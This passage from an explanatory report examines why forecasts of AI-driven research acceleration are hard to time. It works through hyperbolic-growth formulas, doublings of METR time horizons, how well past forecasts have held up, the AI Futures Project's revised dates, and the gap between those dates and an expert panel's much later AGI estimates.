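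Small experiments may not be enough. Davidson says much algorithmic progress might depend on scale, with some methods becoming useful only in very large training runs. If so, millions of AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would soon run out of useful things to test, however well they chose their experiments. He counts METR's finding about bottlenecks as some evidence against this.

AI labour also needs chips. An OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile of AI use was using about $7,500 worth a day by mid-August 2026, twice as much as five weeks earlier, according to dprkay's reading of the company's chart. That figure is probably based on the price customers pay, and dprkay supposes that the real cost might be a tenth as much. Even then, four more doublings would bring the cost to $12,000 a day for each researcher, or about $3 million a year. At the summer's rate, that would take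 about five months. Cheaper models could delay the point where cost limits the use of AI researchers, but until then they will compete with experiments for chips.

If compute becomes the limit, the uplifts researchers report should keep growing while the AECI rises at about the same rate as before. Testing this would require Anthropic to regularly publish figures for labour uplift and experiment compute, including some of the kinds of evidence it redacted from METR's assessment.

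## Why is the timing so hard to predict, and how have dated forecasts done?

Forecasters who agree that AI is speeding up its own development could still disagree by decades about when a takeoff will come. The date depends on a few numbers, and small changes in some of them shift it a lot.

### The time left on a hyperbola

For hyperbolic growth, the time remaining before the singular date has a short formula. Applying Ord's integral to dA/dt = kA^r, from today's level A to infinity and with r above 1, gives

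time left = 1/((r − 1)kA^(r−1))

Today's growth rate, g, is kA^(r−1), so

time left = 1/((r − 1)g)

Only the growth exponent and the current growth rate matter, not how large A already is.

| Growth exponent r | Growing 3% a year | Growing 4% a year | Growing 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 333 years | 250 years | 4.3 years |
| 1.25 | 133 years | 100 years | 21 months |
| 1.5 | 67 years | 50 years | 10 months |
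| 2 | 33 years | 25 years | 5 months |

The 3% and 4% columns suit the world economy, and the 10-fold column suits the effective compute of the largest AI models.

The predicted wait until the singularity is most sensitive to r when r is close to 1. At 3% growth, the wait is 33 years if r is 2, and an error of 0.1 in r changes it to 30 or 37 years. If r is 1.25, the wait is 133 years, and the same error changes it to 95 or 222. Historical data don't come close to determining r that precisely, and Garfinkel's estimates from early population figures include values at which there is no singularity.

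The predicted date also depends on the starting growth rate. Roodman's date of 2047 corresponds to an r of about 1.55 and growth of 6.4% a year in 2019. Actual growth was about 3.7%, and using that rate with the same r moves the date to the late 2060s.

For effective compute, disagreement about r changes the forecast by a few years rather than a few centuries. But the formula assumes that the feedback loop is already at full strength, and AI still does only part of the research. Using the last column therefore first requires a date for when AI will take over the rest, which forecasters usually get by extending an exponential.

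### Counting doublings

If growth is exponential, a forecaster counts the doublings needed to reach a chosen level. METR's 27-hour time horizon of November 2026 would have to double 6.2 times to reach a 2,000-hour work-year, which is 74 times as long.

| Required horizon | Doublings from 27 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each | Starting at 3.6 months, each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
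| 200 hours | 2.9 | 10 months | 20 months | 9 months |
| 2,000 hours | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months | 17 months |
| 20,000 hours | 9.5 | 34 months | 67 months | 23 months |

For the 2,000-hour target, METR's recent doubling time gives autumn 2028 and its older one gives mid-2030. Each tenfold change in the target adds or removes 3.3 doublings, which is a year at the faster rate and almost two at the slower one. The shape of the curve matters less at first. Shrinking doubling times bring the 2,000-hour date forward by only five months, but they bring the 20,000-hour date forward by almost a year. (An S-curve that levels off below the target never reaches it.)

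Nobody knows which row is right. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra suspects that most very long projects consist of shorter tasks, much as a hundred-question maths test consists of a hundred short problems. If so, AI agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to form teams and take on projects of any size. An 80-hour horizon is 1.6 doublings away, about six months at the recent pace, although "consistently" presumably means more than half the time. Cotra thinks such teams probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for them might itself be a two-month task. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* doubts whether any finite time horizon corresponds to AI that could replace a company's software engineers.

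Governments or companies might also slow AI down on purpose, a source of error that has nothing to do with curves. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would describe what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. It had found that its authors had been unclear about this and that some had assumed it all along. A three-year pause therefore wouldn't count against its dates. Its authors are also calling for a pause, so they hope development won't go that fast. Predicting what will actually happen requires adding an estimate of how likely a slowdown is and how long it might last.

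The other source of uncertainty is the delay between a capability and its effects. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists several meanings of "timelines", including the dates when some AI system has a particular ability, when it affects the physical world, and when AI research no longer needs humans. A forecaster could predict the first date correctly and still miss the second by many years.

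### Most recent forecasts were too slow

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

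| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
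| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a maths problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters on both benchmarks, so the typical forecast was even further off. Todd had given the maths problem a 7% chance of being solved by December 2027.

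Todd blames two mistakes for most of the errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the new rate continued. Todd also misread benchmark scores by expecting future gains to be the same number of percentage points as past ones. At a steady rate of improvement, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as a later rise from 10% to 20%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and later forecasts were more accurate.

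The misses are less independent than they look in the table. AI that improves faster than expected at maths will probably also do so at programming and earn more money, so several of these errors are one error about the pace of progress. The misses also come from a single 18-month period, which is too short to show that forecasters will always underestimate it.

Not everything came earlier than forecast. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

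### Cotra's correction

Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how hard it is to correct for having predicted progress that was too slow. On 14 January, Cotra's median for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. In February, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, already half of Cotra's median, and the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. By early March, Cotra no longer found 24 hours very plausible and guessed that the year-end time horizon would be over 100 hours.

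METR put the horizon of the best public models in November at 27 hours, close to the guess Cotra had abandoned. Her correction had seemed sensible because a 12-hour horizon in February, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach about 80 hours ten months later.

Because the tasks changed, this isn't a clean test of either forecast. The February figure may also have been too high. Starting instead from 5.3 hours, the bottom of its 95% interval, gives only about 36 hours by December.

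### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project publishes new dates every few months, along with the assumptions behind them, so its errors are unusually easy to trace. It is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The medians were later because the distribution has a long tail of late dates.

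Until August 2026, the group mainly forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's median dates changed as follows.

| Forecast made | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
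| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster progress on METR's tasks. Kokotajlo cut the assumed doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80%-success time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

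By simple arithmetic, Kokotajlo's taking six weeks off the doubling time brings the forecast forward about three times as much as cutting the required horizon from three years of work to one. The longest 80% horizon at the time was about 1.5 hours, which is 12 doublings short of three years. Those doublings take 66 months at the old rate and 48 at the new one, a saving of 18 months. Lowering the requirement to one year saves about six more. Kokotajlo's published dates are earlier than this arithmetic gives because, in the group's model, growth becomes super-exponential as AI gets close to automating coding.

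In August the group switched its preferred method from time horizons to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the method forecasts an Automated Coder in May 2028.

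An uplift of 20 is easier to defend as a requirement than any particular time horizon, but the current uplift is hard to measure. Based on METR's experiments with software developers, Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff had reported about 4. With his other guesses unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 gives a forecast of spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 gives autumn 2027.

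The group also tried a third method, based on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is less impressive because the same person chose the inputs for all three. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admits it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

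The forecasters were still very uncertain about the date. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after April 2030. Lifland gave the same chance of it arriving after October 2070, and Brendan Halstead, whose median was January 2029, gave the same chance of it arriving after January 2050. They had the same evidence and the same model, and they differed partly because of how much each allowed for the model being wrong. Lifland had made a similar allowance before, choosing 2030 for a similar milestone when an earlier model gave December 2028, and by August thought 2030 looked more accurate.

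### How close has the 2027 scenario been?

The group also dates a takeoff by comparing actual progress with the pace of its own scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories of prediction gave 75%, and taking the median gave 84%. In August the group estimated the pace at 70% to 90%.

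The score also depends on which quantities go into it. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Todd puts Anthropic's revenue that month at around $65 billion a year. Naam finds the scenario far too optimistic about the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Its time horizons at 80% success are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's.

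### From under 4% to a forecast of 2027

Progress outpaced the August forecasts in less than three months, judging by METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate from that assessment that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive.

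All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning one that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. Even Kokotajlo had previously given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They reached 2027 in several ways.

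| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent improvement in research taste (its judgement about which research to do) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, as an exponential | mid-2028 |
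| Keep only the August model's simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The earliest date is the least trustworthy. Discarding simulations that don't match the evidence is a reasonable way to update a model, but the remaining ones come from a small fraction to which the model had assigned a very low probability. If the model's structure is wrong, they may match for the wrong reasons. The forecast also becomes later when the simulations must match the authors' estimate that AI's speed-up was only 1.2-fold in May, because the speed-up then grows more slowly than in most of the simulations that match November alone.

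The simpler extrapolations don't depend on the August model in the same way, but several of them rely on data from Anthropic, whose staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. The agreement among the extrapolations is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five independent forecasts would be. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn of possible errors, though they think these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusion. They tried to explain why the August model had been wrong but reached no firm answer.

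### Why some forecasters don't accept 2027

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He notes that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can change the date dramatically. He also thinks many people reacted too strongly to METR's report because they had failed to react to earlier evidence.

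Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely endorsed METR's findings before becoming more doubtful. One objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute, as a major cause of the acceleration. A company whose researchers had become more productive would want to give them more chips. In one model, doubling the growth rate of experiment compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Very roughly, that would reduce the speed-up attributable to AI from 1.7-fold to 1.4-fold, which would have been less surprising in August.

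Tadepalli also doubts the large uplifts that researchers report. In the same model, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep OpenAI's latest models, which implies an uplift of only about 1.3. But OpenAI asked them to compare those models with GPT-5.2, not with having no AI, so the answer leaves out what they had already gained from GPT-5.2. Tadepalli, too, expects the true uplift to be higher.

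For the later milestone, the most important objection is that METR studied only AI research. The AI Futures Project expects that AI able to do all AI research would soon lead to AI that outperforms experts at almost everything. People with longer timelines often disagree, arguing that AI would still need data from other fields, which takes time to collect. Evidence about the speed of research inside one AI company can't settle that dispute.

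### A gap of twenty years

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports much later dates from a panel polled between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel forecast when most of its own members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. They had to imagine a commercially available system that

- outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, and
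- costs no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the median date was 2050 for experts, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median date for superforecasters was 2047.

These dates are earlier than they would be without the assumption. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, a 40% chance by 2050, and a 50% chance by about 2057. These estimates are approximate because they combine median answers to two separate questions.

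Definitions explain part of the gap between the panel's dates and 2027. A superhuman AI researcher needs to be good at one occupation, while the panel's system must be good at all of them and available on the open market at a reasonable price. But the AI Futures Project's later milestone, AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, requires more skill than the panel's. The project gives it a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, while the panel's experts give a milestone that requires less skill about a 20% chance by 2039. The panel's requirements for cost, commercial release and agreement by a majority of its members could add a few years, but probably not decades.

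The polling date explains less. The panel answered six months before METR's report, which moved the AI Futures Project's dates a long way. In April 2026 Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2030, but by November Lifland expected the more demanding superhuman researcher in 2027. If the panel's date moved five years earlier, twice the difference between Lifland's two dates, it would still be 2045.

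The panel's views have tended to change slowly. It rated AI's likely importance in 2040 twice between mid-2025 and spring 2026, on a scale whose top levels include electricity (8), agriculture (9) and the rise of humans (10). Among the 264 people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Superforecasters may have changed their minds more over a longer period. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a median date of 2060 for advanced AI, though the question was different.

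Most of the gap comes from different expectations about future progress, as the panel's answers about METR's time horizons show. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months, in line with METR's original trend. But the median forecast for reaching an 8-hour horizon was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes 1.2 doublings, so the doubling time after 2026 would have to be well over two years. The medians may come from different people, but together they imply a sharp slowdown almost immediately.

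Superforecasters expected the 8-hour horizon by 2028. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, close to what the panel expected for the end of the year. Todd predicted 6 hours by that date, and in October his forecast seemed on track. If the horizon reaches 6 hours by the end of the year, even a seven-month doubling time would take it past 8 hours by spring 2027, about three years before the experts expected.
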